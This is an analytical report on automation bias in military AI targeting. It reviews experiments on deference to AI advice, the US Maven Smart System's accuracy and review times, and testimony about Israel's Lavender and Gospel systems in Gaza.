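In the 2022 survey that supplied the public sample, the same description had a much smaller effect. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. After adjustment for other factors, the better description made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch their answer on AI advice. Overall, people switched in 23 per cent of trials with advice.

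Horowitz and Kahn's main finding is that people moderately familiar with AI were the most likely to switch in response to AI advice. The predicted rate of switching was 29 per cent for this group, compared with 19 per cent for the least familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with a little knowledge to overestimate how much they know. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting of AI before further training makes them more careful.

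The curve is weaker evidence about mistakes because it includes every switch, even those to a correct answer. Its upper end is also uncertain. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the survey provides little evidence about real experts.

### Random advice about whether to kill

Participants deferred to the machine's advice far more often in a simulated drone war. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed them eight grey pictures of places, marked with enemy or ally symbols, for about two-thirds of a second each. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it had shown enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They had already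 seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 per cent on their own to 53.8 per cent. In the second, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3 per cent of these cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The robot had told them at the start that it could make mistakes.

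Participants assumed that the robot was good at the task although they had seen no evidence of it. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Those who thought it more intelligent reversed their answers more often. The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants reversed 67.9 per cent of the answers disputed by a humanoid with facial expressions, and 65.1 per cent of those disputed by a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. This result suggests that people may also defer to targeting software, even without a humanlike appearance.

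When the robot agreed with participants and they kept their answer, their confidence also rose, by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot's agreement was no more informative than a coin toss. Greipl described this kind of false confirmation in the example of the officer and the unusual gait. An agreement rate would not reveal the problem, because only the person's confidence changes.

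The 60 per cent reversal rate does not show how often officers would reverse their decisions on a machine's advice. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedure. Participants could not look at the symbol again, so they had only a faint memory to check the robot's answer against, and those who felt less sure were more likely to defer to it. Deferring would have been sensible if the robot had been right 90 per cent of the time. The cadets at West Point could compare the aircraft with a guide, and they deferred much less often. A reviewer who can open the original video is probably more like the cadets, while one who sees only a score may be closer to the participants in the drone game.

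In both studies, participants made their own judgments before they received any advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to deliberate before they see a recommendation, as one way to reduce overtrust. Software that nominates targets reverses this order, because the reviewer first learns of a target when the program proposes it. The experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias in real targeting, where the reviewer has no earlier judgment to defend.

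### What people say about trust and what they do

What people say about AI is a poor guide to how they treat its advice, although surveys are cheaper than experiments and armed forces can give them to serving officers. After the aircraft test, Kahn and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed with seven statements about AI. The share of the public who thought AI more accurate than people was 26.6 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed, while among the cadets the share who disagreed was larger by 6.9 points. The cadets were also more worried than the public that AI is dangerous, but they were more excited about it and saw more benefits.

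In the statistical model, participants' opinions of AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Asking officers whether they trust AI may therefore not reveal who will check its recommendations and who will accept a bad one.

Paul Lushenko has surveyed people in the US military more directly. In one study, he and Robert Sparrow asked cadets about AI and future war. Another study used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge invented cases with varying features so that researchers can see which features affect their judgments. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how people should use and oversee it. Because these studies measure attitudes towards imagined systems, they can show what rules officers would support but not how many errors they would catch at the end of a shift.

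*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that recorded the words and choices of 62 US military cadets. The cadets spent three months in a simulated command centre with an adviser who helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a talking robot for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. They then faced a fictional war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians would die. Their options lay on a five-point scale that ran from saving all the civilians, with 6 million deaths in total, to saving all the soldiers, with 4 million.

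The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, and 30 of the 62 cadets moved towards it. These were 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human, almost the same share. When the adviser then recommended the option with the fewest civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. About two-thirds of all the cadets ended with their original answer, and almost all the others ended with one that protected civilians more.

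In their written explanations, cadets with the robot often questioned its moral authority. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Cadets with a human adviser sometimes disagreed with the adviser, but none doubted that the adviser could reason morally. Very few in either group said they were simply following the advice. Despite their distrust of the machine, cadets with the robot as a group shifted their decisions as much as those with a human adviser.

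Tossell and colleagues had no group that answered three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their minds because someone asked them again, or because they found the argument about total deaths convincing. Such changes need not be a bias, since the dilemma has no correct answer. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference between robot and human advisers. Still, it gives a reason not to rely on officers' stated scepticism as a safeguard, particularly for value judgements such as proportionality.

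### Military trials of labels and plans

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes trials with trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each participant played a gunner who controlled a weapon from 500 metres away and protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In videos of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared, holding a rifle or a camera in some clips and a gun or a phone in others, and the gunner had to decide whether to shoot. The researchers added text labels like those of Athena AI, an Australian system that warns operators about people they must not attack. Participants saw the labels and the scene at the same time, as users of a real vision system would. Some labels were correct, some were wrong, and some clips had none.

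The labels had no statistically significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 participants. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred it and tested another 27 people, with the same result. In the clear footage, participants chose correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. In the blurred footage, they did slightly better with wrong labels than with correct ones, probably by chance. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that both the fears and the hopes about such software may be premature.

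Some decisions were hard even with clear footage. The camera had an unusual shape, and many participants apparently mistook it for a weapon. For a stranger in military clothing with a wrong label, the researchers' model estimates a 94 per cent chance of a correct decision if the stranger holds the rifle and a 32 per cent chance if the stranger holds the camera, which means that about two in three participants would have shot the stranger with the camera. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the participants as hesitant to shoot. Correct labels could have helped considerably here, but the model gives no sign that they improved decisions overall, and it does not test whether they helped with the camera in particular.

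One reason may be that half the labels on screen were wrong. Many participants said they stopped trusting the software after its first mistake, and they then ignored correct labels too. The trial therefore shows how people treat software they can see is bad. For future work, the researchers propose using labels that are right 80 per cent of the time. The samples were also so small that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. When the footage was blurred, participants said in 45.2 per cent of their answers about wrong labels that the label had made the decision worse. The decisions themselves showed no such effect, so participants' reports again did not match their behaviour.

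People commit more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that Kahn and colleagues cite. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct nominations has little practice at finding a wrong one. Accurate software may still be safer overall. For example, if it makes 20 errors in 1,000 nominations and relaxed reviewers catch 4, 16 get through, compared with 30 if less accurate software makes 100 errors and alert reviewers catch 70. But a force will overestimate the benefit of the more accurate software if it assumes reviewers will be equally alert with both.

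The U.S. Air Force has tested software that proposes whole plans of attack. In 2025 it ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, human staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of infrared-guided weapons in weather that did not suit them. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, and Claude expected later versions to make fewer mistakes.

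The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* points out that the official announcement was more enthusiastic. That announcement, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". It says two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, although a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 solutions would be faulty, and no staff could examine all 300 in the time the software saves.

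The third experiment gave a much better result. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reports that 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people wrote in about 19 minutes. Breaking Defense (2026) calls the absence of invented facts in this test a "stark contrast" to the subtle errors in earlier ones. If the figures hold up in realistic conditions, staff who reject the software's plans out of distrust would usually make worse decisions.

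The results call for caution because the comparison sets the best software against typical human performance. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of an error in the previous experiment, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Henley does not say how many plans the assessors judged or whether they knew which ones came from software. The tools date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

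These experiments measured the quality of the plans but provide much less evidence on how people treated them. Ashley Nguyen, a first lieutenant who took part, was sceptical at first but came to trust the software after seeing plans that were "about 80% solutions". That trust could be well calibrated if Nguyen went on to find the missing 20 per cent. To test this, the Air Force would have to mix faulty plans with good ones and count how many of the faulty ones its officers notice.

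Laboratory experiments on individual choices also leave out the influence of the organisation. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, errors will follow even when no individual is biased. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two accidents with Patriot missiles in 2003, which killed three people, partly to errors in the system's automated identification and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of accidents in cars, airliners and air defence, therefore looks for remedies in system design and procedures as well as in training.

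### Making a task sound objective

The best evidence that the word "objective" itself can change behaviour comes from consumer research. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) drew on four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 people and two field studies with over 56,000. It found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, and that making a task seem more objective increased both trust and use.

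*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Boston University's summary of the research, describes one of the field studies, which used Facebook adverts for dating advice from an algorithm. A neutral advert simply mentioned the advice. Another added that studies show "objective, quantifiable data" to be the best way to choose whom to date, and people were more likely to click on it. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann explain that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition. A task that seems to need only logic therefore looks suitable for a machine.

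Ranking a target list depends on the aims of the campaign, much as choosing whom to date depends on what a person wants from a relationship. Advertising either choice as a measurement does not make it one. If Castelo and colleagues are right, a company that presents target ranking as a matter of data may win more trust for its software without making the software any better.

However, clicking on an advert requires no commitment and shows only interest. The advert did not lead anyone to follow wrong advice, and the research was partly meant to help people use algorithms that outperform humans. The advert also made a claim about the task, whereas sellers of military software usually make claims about the system. An officer might believe that a program is free of emotion and still think that ranking targets is a job for people.

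Attitudes may also have changed since 2019. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people online to evaluate answers to objective and subjective questions about economics, and varied what they were told about whether a person or an algorithm had written the answers. Participants did not systematically prefer the human answers. If people no longer start with much distrust of algorithms, calling a task objective may reduce that distrust by less than it once did.

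A targeting experiment would therefore need to measure more than trust. Reviewers who hear that a program is objective might accept more of its correct identifications, which would be useful. But they might also stop asking whether a correctly identified target is worth the expected civilian deaths. A test that counts only identification errors, like the one with the aircraft, would not detect that change.

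## Reports from US units that use the Maven Smart System

The volunteers and cadets in these experiments used simple substitutes for military software. US officers who use the real systems have described them to journalists and researchers. One of them, an artillery targeter, distrusted the Maven Smart System at first but ended up clicking "accept" on one suggestion after another. Whether that was a mistake depends on what he was accepting, how often the software was right and how long he had to check each suggestion.

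### From drone footage to a planning map

Project Maven began in April 2017 with the narrow job of finding objects, such as vehicles and people, in drone video. Kraus (2026) recounts the project's origin in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the project's first chief, paid a start-up $120,000 for a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. Early users saw such detections in whatever program they already used to watch drone video. In 2018 Cukor began working with Palantir and others on a separate platform, which became the Maven Smart System.

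The imagery models belong to a separate program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), called NGA Maven. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains that NGA Maven analyses imagery, while the Maven Smart System combines data from many kinds of sources. Officials and journalists often call both "Maven", so a figure for one can easily be mistaken for a figure for the other.

The fullest public description of the platform is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Such sources include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Vision models search the images, and each possible target appears on the map in a yellow box. A user who clicks on the box can compare nearby aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel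 and time to strike, order a strike with one of them, and watch the result on the same screen. CSIS relies partly on official demonstrations and Palantir's documentation, which show how the software is supposed to work under favorable conditions.

Palantir added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, to Maven in late 2024. Klare reports that users could then ask for lists of, for example, radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. According to Military Times, Claude also drafts a legal justification for each strike. Both tasks go far beyond describing what is in a picture. A reviewer has to check the sources to find out whether a justification is true, because the draft alone shows only how well it is argued.

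Maven may draw on a great many sources. Officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) say that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need an eight-hour day to read them.

### What the speed figures count

The claim that 20 people now do the work of 2,000 comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). The 20 made up the targeting cell of the 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina that developed the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco writes that they matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff that handled urgent targets during the US invasion of Iraq. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) dates the result to 2022, while CSIS connects it with the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

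An exercise is an easier setting than an invasion. The organisers choose the practice targets, no civilians live beside them, and engineers from the software companies work alongside the soldiers. Probasco considers details of the system's use unsuitable for publication, so she doesn't give the numbers of targets and errors behind the comparison. A large saving in staff is still likely, because even if the comparison understates the staff needed by a factor of ten, 200 people would be doing the work of 2,000.

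The saving is easiest to believe for the step of passing a target from one unit to another. In an exercise in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite pictures, and the data took 743 minutes to reach the Marine missile system that fired at it. By August 2024 the same step took less than a minute, Brigadier General John Cogbill said in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Twelve hours of copying and forwarding add little to anyone's judgement, although someone may occasionally notice a mistake.

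The daily figures come from an unnamed NGA official. According to Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, the official said that US forces could once hit fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that language models raised it to 5,000. These figures describe the forces' capacity. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives the same numbers for targets the system can "process", which might include many that staff then reject.

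The forces have struck far fewer than 5,000 targets a day. In Iran they hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, but officials put the total for the first 96 hours at just over 2,000, so the pace fell to roughly a third after the first day. Over the first 38 days, the forces averaged about 340 a day. Listing targets faster does not put more aircraft in the air, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that US forces still plan their daily air sorties on a 72-hour timeline.

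The other famous number, 1,000 an hour, is a goal. Probasco reported in 2024 that Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to choose or dismiss a target. In May 2025 the NGA's director still called it a "new vision" (Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). By the time of the Iran war, Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* presented the number as fact, crediting Maven with nominating up to 1,000 targets an hour.

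The hourly and daily numbers therefore measure different things and need not conflict. Staff who made 1,000 decisions an hour around the clock would make 24,000 a day. If they dismissed four targets in five, nearly 5,000 would remain, but nobody has published the share they dismiss.

### How often the software is right

The best-known accuracy figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The comparison includes no figure for human analysts in those conditions, which also make objects harder for people to recognise.

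These numbers are old for AI, and no newer ones appear to be public. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, so it had already improved by 2024. CSIS writes that the platform has improved dramatically since the corps's exercises, but gives no rate. The 60 per cent probably understates what current models can do in clear weather. It is harder to guess how far they have closed the gap in snow or jungle, because that depends on whether anyone has collected pictures of the right vehicles in the right places. *The world this wiki*, a personal website and so a weak source, mentions models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan and 30 per cent in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dust.

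Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still find more targets. Suppose that 1,000 enemy vehicles appear in a day's images and analysts have time to review a tenth of the images. If they spot 84 per cent of the vehicles in their share, they find 84. Software that processes every image and detects 60 per cent finds 600. If anything, a tenth overstates how much analysts can review. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Kraus describes a live raid in which an early algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

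But the example leaves out false alarms, and their number can't be worked out from the 60 per cent figure. The same website reports about ten wrong detections per square kilometre in Ukraine, long after the system arrived there. If that is right, someone would have to reject about 1,000 false detections in a search of 100 square kilometres.

The software's confidence scores may not show whether its identifications are correct. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence scores were 90 per cent. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A force that treated every score above 0.85 as a positive identification would have accepted the program's output, and about three in four of those identifications would have been false.

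Some of Maven's builders have nevertheless argued that machines are better than people at this work. Cukor told Manson that humans in war are "materially corrupt, inefficient, and they get tired". Another key member of the team, who had seen US forces attack their own side in 2011, said that "the machine can't be worse than a human". In the only published comparison of Maven with human analysts, Maven was worse at recognising objects. The team member may still be right about the 2011 attack, because a program that tracks friendly units could have prevented it even if it recognised objects poorly.

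In the 2025 speech, Whitworth said that the agency's analysts and the staff who direct its satellites call balls and strikes with "pure objectivity", like baseball umpires. The comparison suggests honest, impartial reporting, but an honest umpire can still misjudge a pitch. Whitworth later stressed the need to tell combatants from non-combatants, but the measure he offered was "how quickly you're running inference", or how fast the models produce an answer. That delay had shrunk by 80 per cent in a year. He also announced that the agency had accredited two AI models under a new scheme for checking their quality, but gave no error rate for either.

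### Accepting and refusing

In an interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that before these tools, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Some consulted printouts from terminals in different places. Maven now assembles the data, and more of the work is judging the software's suggestions.

According to GZERO Media's summary of Manson's account, a sceptical Army artillery targeter came round to the software and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up on the screen, with little idea why it had flagged them. Kraus quotes Manson's description of an officer agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato".

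Accepting suggestions often does not by itself prove automation bias, and the story does not include how many bad suggestions he accepted or refused. It is more worrying that he could hardly see the reasons for a suggestion, because he would then have had little except the picture to check it against.

The effect of clicking "accept" also matters. CSIS describes an interface in which people validate the labels that AI has put on images. If the targeter was doing that, he was confirming that a shape was a tank, and others would still decide whether to attack it. But they would see that a person had confirmed the label, and if he did so in two seconds, they might rely on his confirmation even though he had barely checked the image.

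Other users have been much more sceptical. Special operations troops in Somalia disconnected an early version because they found it useless. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps at first doubted that AI could help artillery, and one used an obscenity to tell Probasco's team so. Later they noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop, which Probasco regards as justified scepticism.

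The corps did something similar on a larger scale after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that the models were not ready for snow or for the tanks in that war. Staff gathered more satellite pictures and pressed the companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. By May the corps was often sending the Ukrainians possible targets, which it called "points of interest" to avoid the legal meaning of "target". It shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

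These soldiers were checking an algorithm as a whole, which is easier than catching one bad target among many good ones. If half the yellow boxes surround bushes, anyone can see that something is wrong. But a box may correctly identify a lorry outside the suspected drone workshop when the building is really a bakery and the lorry is delivering flour. A user can be right to approve that detection and still help to put the bakery on the target list.

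The corps also had unusual help, with company engineers on hand and a new version of the software every 90 days, and newer users may have less. Since 1 October 2026, every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, can get access to Maven, whereas the previous licence covered only certain units. Terrill reports that Marines can find training materials on a secure website and that an implementation plan will follow separately. A reservist new to the platform may not know that they can switch off a failing algorithm.

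### How long a person has for each target

The published volumes allow a rough estimate of review time, but the number of reviewers is mostly guesswork. The table below uses 20 people for a small team, the size of the corps's targeting cell, and 250 for a large headquarters. The larger figure is based on the assumption that a tenth of Central Command's regular Maven users review targets. Breaking Defense (2024) quotes an officer there who counted about 13,000 Maven accounts and 2,500 regular users.

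The time available for each target is the number of reviewers times the hours each works, divided by the number of targets. The daily rows assume 12-hour shifts, and the hourly row assumes that all 20 people work the whole hour. The third column assumes that reviewers do nothing else and that one person reviews each target. The last column assumes that they spend half their time on other duties and that two people review each target separately.

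| Volume | Reviewers | One reviewer per target, no other duties | Two reviewers per target, half their time on other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 a day (the busiest day for Ukraine) | 20 | 54 minutes | 13 minutes each |
| 1,000 a day | 20 | 14 minutes | 3 minutes 36 seconds each |
| 5,000 a day | 20 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 43 seconds each |
| 1,000 an hour (the Army's goal) | 20 | 72 seconds | 18 seconds each |
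| 1,000 a day | 250 | 3 hours | 45 minutes each |
| 5,000 a day | 250 | 36 minutes | 9 minutes each |

The answer for 1,000 targets a day ranges from under four minutes to three hours, depending on the assumptions.

Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, so if they examine five candidates for every strike, 1,000 strikes a day require 5,000 reviews. But planners can study fixed sites such as air bases long before a war, and the first day's strikes may have drawn on months of work. Early checks can go out of date, though, as the bombing of a school in Minab on that first day suggests.

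The Army's hourly goal is the hardest to defend on these numbers. A trained person can see in 18 seconds whether a yellow box contains a tank, but would need far more than 72 seconds to find out when the picture was taken, whose lorries are outside and who lives next door. The goal is more plausible if most of the 1,000 decisions are easy dismissals that take a few seconds each, leaving more time for the rest.

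### The answer that people decide

Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on 11 March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". His post, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reproduce, also said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at the same command, said that a commander will ultimately answer for a strike, "not a machine or a software engineer".

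If Cukor's estimate is right, it gives this answer considerable support. Analysts who went from spending 3 per cent of their time on analysis to 50 per cent would have almost 17 times as many hours for it. They could handle ten times as many targets, the increase the NGA official attributes to computer vision, and still examine each one for longer than before. If the number of targets rose fiftyfold, from 100 a day to 5,000, each would get about a third as much time as before. Cukor is an advocate and his percentages are round numbers, so these results are rough.

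Manson told Bateman that the promise of a human decision "is not sufficient" for understanding how AI changes the work. She wants to know how short the decisions have become, whether people had enough time, and whether they would doubt the machine or themselves first. Cooper's statement is compatible with almost any answer, because a commander makes the final decision whether they study a file for an hour or approve a list of forty targets that an earlier officer accepted at one click per second.

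General Chris Donahue, one of Maven's chief supporters, led the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine. He agreed with Manson that Maven is a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Maven still requires people to act, but his prediction suggests that some senior officers regard human review as temporary, while Cooper presents it as permanent.

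### What outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about Maven's users comes from people who chose to talk. Manson conducted hundreds of interviews, saw an unclassified demonstration at the 18th Airborne Corps, and told Hendrix that she spoke with Cukor every Friday for a year. She reports failures and critics as well as successes, which makes her book more credible. Kraus still raises the possibility that the military sometimes gave her a curated view, and notes that Project Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' Freedom of Information Act requests. Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon staff and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The team did not attribute quotations, which probably made people more candid but prevents others from following up on what they said.

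These accounts are good evidence that at least one targeter accepted suggestions rapidly and that at least some operators switched algorithms off. They don't show which is more common among Maven's more than 100,000 users, most of whom may never work on targeting. The Marines, for example, have moved their routine situation reports onto the platform. Officials give figures for whole campaigns but don't explain how they were counted. Even small details vary, such as the number of systems Maven had replaced, which Stanley put at eight or nine in March but which had become "six, eight, ten" by September, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.

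Inspectors general have evaluated Maven, but the public cannot read their main findings. A 2022 report by the Pentagon's inspector general, cited by Probasco, praised how the project managed its contracts. In September 2024 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NGA began examining how effectively the agency had integrated Maven into its work and supplied it to military users, according to DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024). They finished in February 2026, but the report is classified, and DoD OIG (2026) lists no redacted version. The public record in Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* shows only that the inspectors made one recommendation, whose text is also classified, and that it remained open. In June the Pentagon's inspector general began checking what officials had done about this recommendation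 and open ones from four other evaluations (DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026)).

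## Testimony and denials about Israel's targeting systems in Gaza

Israeli officers have described a program that scores people, whereas most public testimony about Maven concerns software that finds vehicles and other objects. The officers spoke anonymously about the war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, and one said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects much of their account.

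### Scoring a person and nominating a building

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends fixed targets such as buildings and tunnels. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes it as software built on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted calls, satellite pictures and social networks and return coordinates. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to cover the ground it had dug up to bury rockets, and did a week's work in 30 minutes. Recommendations that an analyst approves go into a "target bank".

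The fullest account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the Israeli-Palestinian news site published in April with its sister publication Local Call. Lavender reportedly rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known members, and it looks for the same features in everyone else, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing address or phone number. A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the people on the list and alerts a targeting officer when one of them enters the family home.

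Analysts can recheck a nominated tunnel, but a person's score rests on proxies such as phone numbers and addresses, and war changes what those proxies mean. "In war, Palestinians change phones all the time," one officer said. People whose homes are destroyed also change address, so behaviour that once marked out a few militants becomes ordinary. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) describes how Ali, an IT technician, moved in with his aunt after a bomb struck his neighbourhood in October 2024. Two weeks later, he was on the roof near midnight, looking for a signal to upload files, when a strike landed about 20 metres from him. The account does not establish whether any software had flagged him, but his change of address and late-night search for a signal had innocent explanations.

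For a strike on a home to hit the intended fighter, the person targeted must be a fighter, the phone must still be theirs, and they must still be in the house when the bomb lands. If each condition holds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all three hold in only 73 per cent of strikes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). According to +972 Magazine, officers sometimes bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had checked in real time.

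The tools have continued to develop. Sylvia (2025), an analyst at the defence institute RUSI, describes a language model that Israeli intelligence reportedly trained on intercepted Arabic conversations so that analysts can ask it about individuals.

### "The machine did it coldly"

Six intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war spoke to +972 Magazine. McKernan and Davies (2024) reported the same testimony in the Guardian article *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*. The two reports share quotations word for word, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

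The officers said that Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people at its peak. Before the war, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed it off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, a summary of the Guardian report. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people on Lavender's list by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. Commanders then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen someone.

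An error rate of 10 per cent on a list of 37,000 means 3,700 people wrongly listed. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. More importantly, the result holds only for the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. B., a senior officer, said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that at times the list filled up with police and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data also included civil defence workers labelled "Hamas operative". If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some of these civilians as correct identifications.

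For alleged junior fighters, B. said, he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." He listened to whether the voice was a man's or a woman's, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and a female voice meant a mistake. But he said the most common mistake was that a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, which the check could not catch.

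B. nevertheless defended the program, saying he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine "did it coldly," which "made it easier."

This is direct evidence that someone who approved strikes believed a machine was objective. When B. said that the system had "proven itself", he meant that it was accurate, and the sample gave him some grounds for this. The coldness he described is freedom from emotion, which the system did have. His remark that it "made it easier" describes his own experience rather than the list. His testimony is more credible because it does not help his case against the bombing policy. He agreed to the interview partly because he thought the policy was disproportionate and dangerous for Israelis in the long run, and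 he could have blamed the machine for it.

B. wanted to keep emotion out, and the scores may have been as free of it as he believed, but angry and hurried people decided which scores were high enough and what to do about them. He called the early atmosphere "painful and vindictive" and said that superiors shouted at his unit for more targets. Another officer, D., saw "an element of revenge" in the number of civilian deaths that commanders would accept. A third source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

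Other officers relied on Lavender without believing it was objective. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, so the army should accept the program's margin of error and "live with it". Another thought every feature Lavender used was inaccurate. They had the same orders as B., which suggests that the procedure did not depend on officers trusting Lavender.

### The military's reply

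In the opening sentence of its reply to The Guardian, the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributed others to a "flawed understanding of IDF directives and international law". The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) includes this sentence, but the IDF's own page, which otherwise carries the same text, does not.

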